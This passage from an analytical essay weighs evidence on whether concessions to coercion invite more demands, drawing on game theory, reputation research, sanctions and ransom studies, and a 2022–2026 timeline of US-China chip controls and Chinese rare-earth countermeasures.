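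Repeated offers cause a more practical difficulty. Suppose a coercer first claims 90, which the target accepts half the time, and then falls back to 50 if the target refuses. The coercer averages 70, compared with the 50 it would get by opening at 50. Samin's answer is to reject every opening offer, explain the rule and apply it only to the other side's final position. But governments bargain for months, and a better offer may reflect a real change in costs. A target that refuses to consider it will lose deals that both sides wanted.

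To commit itself to such a rule, a government would have to know *v* and *c* fairly well. If it refuses two-thirds of the time because it believes that *c* is 5, but *c* is actually 2, the coercer still gains 2 on average from each threat. Samin advises never yielding when the other side's payoffs are unknown, but that could be ruinous for a country whose factories are about to close. The government would also have to carry out a refusal selected by chance even when yielding would do less harm at that moment, which is the same difficulty as in the chain-store paradox. Ministers would find it hard to tell carworkers that they had lost their jobs because of a random draw.

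A government might achieve something similar without dice by handing the decision to a legislature or a council of member states and giving up the power to override the result. The coercer would then face a real chance of refusal that nobody fully controls. Large demands would probably fail more often than small ones, as the rule requires. But the chance of refusal is unlikely to match the right figure, and the coercer could lobby those voting. The coercer would also see too few decisions to distinguish a policy of yielding 70% of the time from one of yielding 90%.

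### A deterrence strategy for AI systems

AI policy proposals have begun to use the language of deterrence. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. They gave the highest importance score to a national AI deterrence strategy, meaning clear government policies to discourage other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from several of its recommendations, although it does not name this one among them. A ranking by such a small group shows what specialists worry about, but it is not evidence that the strategy would work.

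Theft is brute force, not coercion, but the same calculation applies with a few changes. Here *r* is the chance that the theft fails. Hardware that protects a model's weights while the model runs would raise *r*, as would tamper-resistant modules to hold the weights, and both are also on the experts' list of priorities. Retaliation is more useful here than for a target that usually yields, because a victim that can identify the thief can punish both successful and failed thefts. Suppose a stolen model is worth 100, thefts fail 60% of the time and the victim identifies the thief half the time. A penalty of more than 80 would then make theft unprofitable.

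A state that cannot obtain compute by threats has more reason to steal models that others have trained, so a government that becomes better at refusing demands for chips will also need to protect its AI companies' models more carefully.

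## What research on disputes between states shows

Kreps and Wilson assumed that challengers revise their opinion of a target after watching how it treated earlier challengers. *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) reports that in the 1970s the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found "massive evidence" that leaders worry about what others will infer from their conduct, but little evidence that others draw such inferences.

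### Why some researchers doubt that reputations form

Ted Hopf studied the speeches and writings of Soviet leaders for a 1994 book on American policy in the Third World. He found that they inferred nothing about Europe or East Asia from what the United States did in less important places. If Schelling was right that American threats were interdependent, Soviet leaders should have taken the American defeat in Vietnam as a sign that the United States might not fight for West Germany either. When the United States stood firm in the Third World, neither Leonid Brezhnev nor Mikhail Gorbachev drew the lesson that American leaders intended.

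Jonathan Mercer offered a psychological explanation in a 1996 book on the crises before the First World War. People tend to attribute an opponent's unwelcome behaviour to its character and its welcome behaviour to circumstances. A rival's retreat is welcome, so leaders conclude that circumstances forced it and do not expect it to happen again. On this theory, Beijing would attribute an American concession on chips to a shortage of magnets, but would see a refusal as a sign of American hostility. Washington could therefore gain a reputation for resolve by refusing but could not lose one by yielding.

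One weakness of this argument is that the circumstances that led a state to yield can last. If Beijing thinks Washington yielded because it was short of magnets, and Washington is still short a year later, Beijing has good reason to try again, whatever it thinks of American character.

Daryl Press studied what leaders said to each other in private. His 2005 book covers German assessments of Britain and France in 1938–39, American and British assessments of the Soviet Union during the Berlin crises of 1958–61, and American assessments during the Cuban missile crisis. *The Credibility of Power* (Press 2004) reports that German leaders believed British and French threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany, regardless of whether the Allies had kept earlier commitments.

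If Press is right, a coercer deciding whether to threaten Washington would consider how many months' supply of magnets American factories have, and would care little about what Washington did last year. That would undercut Pericles's warning, but not the argument that concessions strengthen the coercer, because leaders who judge opponents by their present power will push harder against a target that has just handed some of its power over.

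### Two centuries of militarised disputes

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the sceptics' claim statistically, using a data set of 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001 that ranged from threats of force and border violations to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether the first had started a dispute with the second, and whether the second had recently yielded to anyone.

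The researchers counted a country as yielding if it gave in without using force. Their main measure left out countries that fought and lost, because onlookers could see such a defeat as a sign of either weakness or resolve. Egypt, for example, lost the 1973 war against Israel but gained politically, partly because it had been willing to fight a stronger opponent. On this measure, a country that yielded scored 1 the following year, and the score fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero after a decade.

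The researchers controlled for the two countries' power, distance, alliances and forms of government, and for whether either was a major power. They also controlled for how many disputes the target had been in over the previous ten years. This last control is important because a country that is always quarrelling will sometimes yield and will often face new challenges, even if the one has nothing to do with the other. Adding it reduced the effect of yielding, but a large effect remained:

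| What the target did the year before | Chance of a new challenge, compared with a target that had not done so for ten years |
|---|---|
| Yielded, without the control for past disputes | More than 2.5 times as high |
| Yielded, with that control | More than twice as high |
| Yielded, leaving out challenges from the country it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory, counting only new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
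| Fought and won | About a third lower |

These ratios apply to rare events. If a neighbour has a 1% chance of starting a dispute in a given year, a recent concession would raise that to a little over 2%. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that yielding changed the risk slightly more than did the difference between a pair of full democracies and a pair that includes a full autocracy.

Onlookers were more likely to challenge a country that had yielded to somebody else, though the original challenger reacted more strongly (third row). Challengers also seemed to consider what the dispute was about (fourth row). Yielding on other matters appeared to raise the risk of a territorial challenge, but the effect was far smaller than that of yielding over territory and was not statistically significant. A change of leader made no detectable difference, so challengers apparently judge a new government by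 its predecessor's record.

Another version of the test used each country's whole record over ten years, giving recent disputes more weight. The score is the weight of the disputes in which the country yielded minus the weight of those it won, divided by the total weight. A country that yielded last year (weight 0.9), had a stalemate four years ago (0.6) and won five years ago (0.5) would score (0.9 − 0.5)/2.0 = 0.2. A country that yielded in its only dispute would score 1. The results were much the same, and they suggest that standing firm in other disputes can partly make up for a concession.

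### Where the sceptics may have looked in the wrong place

Archival records rarely show leaders mentioning an opponent's past conduct, which seems to suggest that it matters little. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that leaders leave it out because past conduct works mainly by changing what they believe about an opponent's interests. An official who watched Washington give up one chip control might write only that "the Americans do not care much about chips". A historian would classify that as a judgment about interests, although it came from a past concession.

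Sceptics may also have missed the effect of reputation because they mostly studied discussions during crises. Before a crisis, a government considering a threat has little to go on except the target's record. Once the crisis begins, it can watch troop movements and listen to negotiators, so it talks about those. By then, a reputation for weakness would already have had its main effect, encouraging the challenge. Argentina's foreign minister, for example, drew the lesson of Suez and Rhodesia before the invasion of the Falklands.

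*What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) adds the case of Saddam Hussein, who said that the United States had left Lebanon "immediately when some marines were killed". He took this and later episodes as evidence that Americans would not accept the casualties needed to overthrow him.

In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain reports that between 1945 and 2007, when the United States threatened a target in a crisis to make it change its behavior and the target defied it, the United States always carried out the threat. Yet most such American threats after the Cold War failed. Saddam Hussein, for example, expected an American attack in 2003 and resisted anyway. She concludes that a country can have a strong reputation for starting a fight and a weak one for enduring the losses it brings.

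The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the exchange between them suggests, since Saddam was judging American endurance by past American conduct. In the dispute over chips, Washington has shown repeatedly that it will impose controls. Beijing still needs to know how long Washington will put up with a magnet shortage to keep them, and the best evidence is how the last shortage ended.

### What the figures cannot rule out

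Pfundstein Chamberlain also objects that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did not measure anyone's perceptions. They measured how one dispute ended and whether another began. The same pattern could appear if a lasting weakness led a country to yield and also attracted challenges.

In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 20 have a hidden weakness, such as a divided army. In one year, half of the weak countries yield, as do 5% of the others. The next year, rivals challenge 20% of the weak countries and 5% of the others, regardless of who yielded. Of the 14 countries that yielded, 10 are weak, so rivals challenge about 16% of them. Only 10 of the remaining 86 are weak, so rivals challenge about 7% of those. To a researcher who could not see the weakness, yielding would appear to more than double the risk of a challenge, although it has no effect.

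The control for national power reduces this problem. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also ran a test that allowed for permanent differences between pairs of countries, and yielding still predicted new challenges. But neither step accounts for a weakness, such as a shortage of magnets, that lasts several years and does not show up in statistics on population, industry and armed forces.

If general weakness explained the pattern, territorial challenges should follow any kind of concession, but territorial concessions had by far the largest effect. An unresolved border dispute could explain that, because a neighbour that gained some territory may have wanted more from the start. It doesn't explain why states outside the dispute also make challenges. Each alternative explanation fits some of the evidence, and the two together might fit most of it.

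Renshon and colleagues avoided the problem by running an experiment with invented histories. In August 2014 they asked 1,804 people in the United States about a territorial dispute between "Country A" and "Country B". Some, chosen at random, read that A had backed down in earlier crises with B, and others read that it had stood firm. On average, the first group put the chance that A would stand firm this time at 35%, and the second group put it at 80%. This 45-point gap was about the same whether A was stronger than B, weaker or equally strong, which counts against Press's view that leaders look at present power.

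A change of leader reduced the effect, but most of it remained. In a second experiment, which used a detailed scenario about Iran and the United States, a record of firmness raised the expected chance that Iran would stand firm from 32% to 66%.

The experiments assigned histories to participants at random, so no hidden weakness could have caused both the earlier retreat and the participants' answers. This makes them good evidence that people draw this kind of inference when shown a simple record. But officials have to decide for themselves which of many past episodes is relevant, and they may disagree about who yielded. The review article *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020) describes recent books as a step towards consensus that reputation matters, but finds that researchers still know little about the psychology of the people who judge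 reputations.

### Economic pressure and the fear of the next demand

None of these studies concerns trade, but *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) deals with economic coercion directly. It starts from two cases in which, unexpectedly, the sanctions that did more economic damage achieved less. The United Nations sanctions that followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, and nearly every major trading partner took part. Iraq gave up no territory until an American-led coalition attacked. In 1991 and 1992 the United States, acting alone, withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it from building new settlements in the occupied territories. The cost to Israel was much smaller, yet a new Israeli government agreed to the demand in August 1992.

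Drezner attributes the difference to how much future conflict each target expected. A government that expects many more conflicts with the coercer fears that the coercer will exploit what it gains from a concession and treat the target as weak, the two dangers that Fearon's model and the reputation model describe. A government that expects few further conflicts can consider the present demand on its merits.

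For example, suppose sanctions would do 10 units of harm to a target. If the target is a friend of the state imposing them and expects conceding to cause 2 units of harm later, it will give up anything worth less than 8 to end the sanctions. If it is a rival and expects 7 units of later harm, it will give up only something worth less than 3.

A coercer, however, will sanction a rival even if the sanctions hurt it almost as much as the rival, because it values the rival's losses and wants to look tough in later disputes. It will threaten a friend only if the sanctions would hurt the friend much more than the coercer. Governments therefore use sanctions most readily against rivals, from whom they gain least, a pattern Drezner calls the sanctions paradox.

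The opening cases are weak evidence on their own. The UN demanded that Iraq surrender a country it had just conquered, while the United States asked Israel to stop building settlements. Israel was also asking for a new benefit, so withholding the guarantees was closer to refusing a trade than to threatening harm. Drezner also tests the argument with sanctions statistics, Russian pressure on the 14 other former Soviet republics, and American pressure over the nuclear programmes of both Koreas. He concludes that expectations of conflict account for more cases than rival explanations do.

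Domestic politics is one of those rival explanations. Sanctions hurt exporters but help firms that replace imports, and a government can steer the benefits to its supporters. After Britain and its partners imposed sanctions on Rhodesia, black households' incomes fell while white households' incomes rose. Chinese chipmakers have a similar interest in American controls, which keep out their strongest competitor. A refusal by Beijing would therefore not show that it fears further demands.

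Drezner's argument is about what targets expect, and their fears could be exaggerated. It also implies a bias in the historical record, in the opposite direction from the one caused by hidden weakness. If governments refuse when they most expect further demands, concessions will come disproportionately from governments with little to fear. A count of what followed those concessions would make yielding look safer than it is for a government facing a determined rival. The United States and China each expect years of conflict with the other, so neither should conclude from disputes between allies that yielding is safe.

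Research on sanctions has also examined the coercer's reputation. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite a 2013 study by Timothy Peterson of how the United States' record in making sanctions threats affects later threats. Because such work is not about the target's reputation, it does not show whether a target that yields to economic pressure will attract more of it.

### When standing firm backfires

Refusing to yield can also damage a reputation for resolve. In 1965 a US Defense Department memo attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting the country's reputation. But the war made Americans much less willing to fight another one, and other governments could see that.

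Joshua Schwartz's doctoral thesis, *Dovish Reputation Theory* (2022), studies how backing down and fighting affect a country's reputation for resolve. It uses survey experiments on the public and on British members of parliament, statistics on party manifestos and militarised disputes, and histories of the First World War and the first Iraq war. Schwartz finds that backing down harms a country's reputation for resolve, other things being equal. Fighting can also harm that reputation if the country is left visibly weary of war, and this harm can equal or exceed the benefit of not backing down. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Reluctance to Back Down Is No Reason to Fight* (2026), Schwartz expects weariness when the costs are high, when few direct security interests are involved, when the aim is to change another country's regime, or when the war ends in defeat.

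In Treisman's model, refusing uses up resources, whereas Schwartz's argument is about the will to refuse. A government could have ample stockpiles and still lose the support of voters and manufacturers who have been through one trade war and do not want another. Beijing could easily track this loss of support because carmakers complain in public.

Weariness would probably be milder in a magnet shortage than in the wars Schwartz studied, because people would lose money and jobs rather than their lives. Governments also describe chip controls as a matter of national security, which may help keep public support. But an open-ended shortage could seem like a lot of hardship over something as minor as an older chip.

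Earlier research by Paul Huth and several co-authors also found that countries that had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse in later dealings with the same opponent, and so did countries that had bullied it. This may be because opponents exploit weakness but also resent and resist aggression. The finding doesn't fit well with the view that more firmness is always better.

### Concessions to kidnappers

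People who argue against yielding often compare coercion by states with kidnapping for ransom. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) estimated that kidnappers' successes in negotiation led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For 1978–2013, they estimated an increase of 26% to 57%. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, reports that Sandler summed up the result as "trading one for one", meaning that each hostage a government buys back leads to roughly one more abduction.

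Countries that supposedly never pay kidnappers differ less from countries that do than their policies suggest. *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (Jenkins, 2018) reports that in 2001–2013 kidnappers won concessions in about 11% of cases involving Americans and 10% of those involving Britons. The figure was about 24% for ten countries with a reputation for paying, including France, Germany and Italy.

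Other researchers have not found the same effect. A 2015 study from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center concluded that jihadist groups mostly seized whoever was available, and that kidnappings of French citizens had not noticeably increased despite France's reputation for paying. New America, a think tank, examined 1,185 Western hostages taken between 2001 and 2016 and found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken. The policy did affect what happened to hostages afterwards. Jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union but only one in four Americans.

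The studies may disagree partly because they compared different things. If a group spends a French ransom on guns and vehicles, it can then kidnap more people of every nationality. The ransom would lead to more kidnapping by increasing the group's means, not by affecting France's reputation, and French citizens would be no more likely to become victims than anyone else. A comparison between nationalities would miss this effect. The West Point researchers allowed for that possibility.

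Guerrilla kidnappings in Argentina in the early 1970s are the clearest example of growing demands. Companies paid, and ransoms quickly rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. The government refused to make concessions, and the guerrillas switched from kidnapping officials to kidnapping business executives. Similarly, if a government refuses to trade chips for magnets, the coercer could turn to individual manufacturers and set conditions for each licence.

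Jenkins found that kidnapping declined mainly where the authorities caught the kidnappers or destroyed their organisations, whatever the policy on ransoms. Governments cannot arrest a coercing state, so the nearest equivalent is to remove its means of pressure, for example by building magnet factories in other countries.

States also differ from kidnappers in ways that should make concessions safer. A successful kidnapping is easy for others to copy, but no other country can cut off magnet supplies on China's scale. A kidnapper usually has no other dealings with the victim's government, so the government has nothing to withhold if the kidnapper strikes again. Washington and Beijing trade with each other, so either can make a concession depend on the other's later conduct.

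Terrorist groups may also become more violent after a concession because their moderates leave. *Conciliation, Counter-Terrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2005) presents a model in which only moderates accept the government's offer, leaving extremists in control of the group. A state is less likely to split in this way because leaders who oppose a deal usually cannot keep cutting off magnet supplies by themselves.

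However, a state is much harder to outlast than a gang, and it can plan over decades. It can also make better use of a concession, since a large delivery of chips could strengthen its whole economy and armed forces, while a ransom funds more kidnappings.

### How much of this applies to chips

The evidence best supports Pericles when the same coercer raises the same subject again, which describes relations between Washington and Beijing over chips well. The evidence that other states imitate the coercer is weaker, since onlookers in the militarised disputes reacted about half as strongly as the full sample did. Onlookers would probably react even less over chips because they lack similar leverage.

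The size of the effect can't be applied to disputes over chips. The data set covers threats, displays and uses of force, so it would not include a dispute confined to export licences. The fifteenfold increase comes from disputes over territory, and land keeps its value while chips become outdated. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found a similar pattern in disputes over a country's regime but not in disputes over its policies, which would include chip controls, possibly because the policy category is so varied. Yielding on a chip control may therefore be weak evidence of how a state would act in a tariff or fishing dispute, though it could still be strong evidence of how it would act over another chip control.

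The frequency of demands is also a poor measure when they are already common. If Beijing already has an 80% chance of making some new demand in any year, a concession can't double that chance, as it could for a rare event. The effect would have to appear in what Beijing asks for, how soon it asks and how long it holds out.

Joe Clare and Vesna Danilovic studied long-standing rivals and found that countries that had backed down were more likely to start a later dispute, perhaps to repair their reputations. In 1975, soon after the fall of Saigon, President Gerald Ford reacted forcefully to Cambodia's seizure of an American container ship, partly to show that the United States still had resolve. Similarly, a president who had loosened one chip control might tighten another to look firm. If Beijing then threatened to cut off magnets, an observer who counted only Beijing's threats would blame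 the original concession, even though Beijing might not have made the threat without the second control.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did not test whether yielding makes the next demand larger, because nobody can observe what the coercer would have demanded next if the target had refused. In disputes over chips, the best available substitute is to compare each new demand with what the coercer was asking for before the concession.

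## The United States and China, 2022 to 2026: what followed each concession

Between 2022 and 2026 the United States and China each tightened controls on the other, loosened some of them, and tightened others again. No other pair of governments has made as many concessions over chips and related materials, so this is the best place to look for a precedent effect. Americans who warn against yielding treat Washington as the target of coercion, while Chinese officials describe the same events as coercion of Beijing.

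### From the first chip controls to the rare-earth licences

Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 without attaching a demand. Beijing complained to the World Trade Organization, but took almost nine months to announce export licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. After that it reacted faster. In October 2023 Washington closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell modified chips, and within days Beijing announced licence requirements for graphite exports. In December 2024 the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and the next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

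The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes the ban as retaliation for the widening chip controls, and puts China's share of the world's primary low-purity gallium at 99%. The same Chinese notice forbade sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the American military. That prohibition was still in force in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

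Beijing went from requiring licences to imposing a ban in under two years, before Washington had conceded anything. Any increase in Chinese pressure after the later American concessions may only have continued this earlier trend.

The next round began in April 2025, when President Trump announced steep new tariffs. Two days later, Beijing began to require licences for seven rare earths. That month it also barred exports of dual-use goods to 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). A few days later, Washington imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within the earlier limits. China therefore introduced the rare-earth licences, its strongest means of pressure, in response to tariffs, and only later used them to bargain over chips.

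### Geneva, London and the return of the H20

In Geneva on 12 May 2025 the two governments cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days, and Beijing agreed to suspend the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. The next day BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. Beijing accused Washington of undermining the agreement. At the end of May Washington, which accused Beijing of holding back magnets, restricted sales of chip-design software to China.

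Each government could say that it had made a concession in Geneva and received a new restriction in return. But BIS had its own reason to publish the Huawei warning that week. It issued the warning together with its decision to drop a Biden-era rule on worldwide chip exports, which companies would otherwise have had to obey from 15 May. The Geneva statement also set no deadline for China to issue licences, so slow licensing did not clearly violate it.

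Negotiators met again in London in June. In July BIS lifted the software restriction as China resumed issuing magnet licences, and Washington told Nvidia that it would license the H20. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the chip was part of the agreement over magnets. By that account, Washington had relaxed a control on an AI chip to end a magnet shortage. But the control was only three months old, so Chinese companies got back a chip they had been free to buy in March.

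Beijing's next steps suggest that it did not badly want the H20. At the end of July its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. The reports that Beijing wanted looser controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in August. Discouraging H20 purchases while seeking memory would make sense if Beijing's priority was its own chip industry, because Nvidia's chips can take sales from Huawei, while imported memory would help Huawei make more chips.

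### The Affiliates Rule and the truce

In late September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Until then, a listed company could often keep buying American technology through an unlisted subsidiary. Within two weeks of the rule, Beijing announced its second and much broader set of rare-earth controls, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

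Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. In the main exchange, as Ganglani (2026) summarises it in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, Trump lowered tariffs, while Beijing promised to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, buy soybeans again and pause its rare-earth controls. Washington also suspended the Affiliates Rule, and Beijing suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule is the clearest American concession of these years, because Washington made it only six weeks after publishing the rule and after a Chinese threat.

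*China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) reports an unwritten bargain in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps supplying critical minerals. If that is right, Beijing got the suspension of one rule and could also expect no new ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) has since moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The rule will take effect after that date unless the bureau acts again. On the day of the American renewal, Beijing announced that it would suspend its controls on the 16 American entities for another two months. Exporters still need a licence to supply them, Xinhua reported.

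### The H200 and the summits of 2026

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China, though not its newer Blackwell chips. The truce was less than six weeks old and Beijing was not publicly threatening a new cut-off, so it is unclear what threat Washington would have been yielding to.

From December 2025 to May 2026 the Commerce Department made a large concession on paper, approving shipments of 879,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). But in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*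 (2026). Beijing's push for self-reliance probably explains much of the gap, and American licence conditions may explain some of it.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and Xi visited Washington in September. The two meetings produced new bodies for trade and investment, a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, a promise of better communication about AI risks, and an extension of the truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). None of these loosened a chip control. Beijing welcomed the extension, saying it gave the two sides room to negotiate (The Straits Times, 2026, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*). But *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) notes that the extension left the disputes over rare earths and technology restrictions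 to the next round of talks.

The truce did not stop either side from imposing other restrictions. China put ten American companies on its export control list in June. In August it tightened export controls on drones, began a security review of imported printers and copiers, and took action against six American entities. It took these steps in response to restrictions by the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the steps "overall restrained" and threatened more if Washington added restrictions.

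### The rule of 16 November

In November 2026 the Republicans lost control of Congress, and a scandal briefly forced Jensen Huang out as Nvidia's chief executive. Both events helped people in Washington who wanted tighter controls.

On 16 November BIS released its rule on remote access. The rule requires licences for data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies, and for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. It also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a design from an unapproved company is not a restricted chip. Morrison Foerster notes an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers in the five countries. Stan reports that Chinese firms can also still rent compute in the United States and use foreign data centres for systems that recommend content.

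The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Four days later the Commerce Department added seven South-East Asian entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

China's commerce ministry had warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Washington persisted, but on 24 November Beijing still extended its pause on the minerals ban from 28 November to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines said it would buy 50 Boeing jets, helping to meet a pledge China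 had made at the May summit.

The main steps were these:

| Date | Step | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts advanced chips and tools | China announces gallium and germanium licences nine months later |
| December 2024 | US restricts memory and more tools | China bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US the next day |
| April 2025 | US raises tariffs | China licenses seven rare earths; US restricts the H20 |
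| May 2025 | Both cut tariffs at Geneva | US warns against Huawei chips; magnets arrive slowly |
| July 2025 | US frees design software and the H20; China resumes magnet licences | China discourages H20 purchases and reportedly asks for memory |
| September 2025 | US issues the Affiliates Rule | China announces much broader rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Both suspend recent controls for a year | Both later renew for two months |
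| December 2025 | US approves the H200 | Few chips reach China |
| May 2026 | Summit sets up trade and investment bodies | China restricts ten American companies in June |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote access | China extends its minerals pause |

### Whether Beijing asked for more

The table does not show a steady rise in Chinese demands. The demand for high-bandwidth memory is the best example of a larger demand after a concession, but its timing is uncertain. Washington had restricted the memory in December 2024, and the two sides had been negotiating since May 2025, so Beijing may have asked for it before Washington released the H20, and before newspapers learned of the request.

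Beijing's public statements reveal little about whether a concession led it to demand more, because its ministries already regularly call on Washington to withdraw its restrictions altogether. A better sign is what Beijing is prepared to use its leverage for. It accepted the truce even though the published terms left the memory controls unchanged. If the H20 concession did encourage Beijing to ask for looser memory controls, Washington was able to refuse without losing its supply of minerals.

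No comparable demand for chipmaking tools became public after the H200 decision. Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Xi pressed Trump on Taiwan instead. A concession on Taiwan would be far larger than one on memory chips, but Chinese leaders have pressed American presidents about Taiwan for decades, so the chip sales may have had nothing to do with it. Xi's private requests may also differ from what his officials publish.

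The evidence is clearer that Beijing has been slow to deliver its side. A year after the truce, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated. China was on course to buy the 25 million tonnes of soybeans it had promised for 2026, but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told AsiaOne that Beijing now keeps its promises in stages so that it can slow down if Washington takes a tougher line.

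A target in this position suffers from weak assurance even if the demands never grow. Washington made a concession in return for magnets, received only some of them, and still has to worry about the rest. Shen described the practice as a lesson the Chinese had learned, presumably from restrictions that followed earlier agreements. But slow deliveries also give American officials reason to doubt the truce and to see less harm in imposing a new control. Both governments now commit only for short periods, since each renewed its suspensions in November for just two months.

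### Why Beijing held back in November

Beijing responded to the American measures of December 2024, April 2025 and September 2025 within two weeks of each. In November 2026 it had an unusually easy way to retaliate, because the ban on gallium and the other minerals would have returned automatically. Three days before the deadline, officials acted to prevent that. Their action is better evidence of restraint than a mere absence of retaliation would have been.

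The simple form of reputation theory predicts that Beijing would instead have used minerals as leverage again. Washington had backed down over the Affiliates Rule in 2025, so Beijing could have concluded that Washington gives in when minerals are at risk. The new rule also threatened China with a larger loss, since Chinese developers rely heavily on compute rented abroad.

Chinese experts gave The Straits Times several reasons why Beijing was waiting. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, and that the response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch". Xi also has a domestic reason to want calm, since the Communist Party holds a leadership congress in 2027. A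 former CIA official thought that Trump's public support for Huang's return to Nvidia would reassure Beijing that Trump still favoured selling it technology.

The restraint may not last. Beijing took nine months to announce its first mineral controls after October 2022, so eight days without retaliation are weak evidence about the following year. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends on 10 January, 17 days before the minerals pause, so Beijing will know what Washington has done before it has to decide.

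A more troubling interpretation for Washington is that Beijing's reputation for coercion may now be strong enough that it does not have to make threats. If US officials quietly issue generous licences under the new rule because they remember the magnet shortage of 2025, Beijing will have gained from the earlier concession without making a new demand, and a count of its demands would not include that gain.

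### The same events seen from Beijing

Beijing's position is that the coercion began in October 2022 and that its own measures since then have been countermeasures. The order of events mostly supports this account. China's minerals ban of December 2024, its licensing requirements of April 2025 and its controls of October 2025 each came shortly after an American measure. But this timing does not make them purely defensive. The October controls were long and technical and borrowed from American rules, so Beijing had probably drafted much of them before the Affiliates Rule appeared.

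If Beijing is the target of coercion, the relevant concessions are China's, and new American controls followed several of them. The Huawei warning came a day after the Geneva agreement. BIS issued the Affiliates Rule less than three months after China resumed magnet licences, and it released the remote-access rule a week after both governments renewed their suspensions. A Chinese official who shared Pericles' view could cite this record to argue that accommodating the Americans only encourages them.

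But Washington had reasons for each step that did not depend on how Beijing behaved. The October 2023 rule, the Affiliates Rule and the November 2026 rule each closed a loophole in existing restrictions. Chinese restraint could still have contributed by making it seem safe to close them. BIS would probably not have issued the November rule so readily if magnet shipments had stopped the week before.

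Early retaliation did not prevent further American controls either. China banned mineral exports the day after the December 2024 chip rules, and the Biden administration issued more chip rules in January. American policy changed only when China restricted rare earths, which American factories could not quickly replace. This resembles Press's view that governments judge an opponent by its present power. China succeeded in 2025 because the United States depended on its rare-earth magnets, and it would probably have succeeded even if Washington had refused every earlier request.

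Beijing's own reputation is now at stake as well. It promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, but extended a concession when Washington did. Members of Congress who want more restrictions can cite this as proof that China will tolerate them. The extension of 24 November cannot have prompted their earlier efforts. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, before the extension, a senator introduced a bill to revoke China's normal trade status, and a House committee called for limits on investment in Chinese aerospace.

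### Capitulation, exchange or commerce

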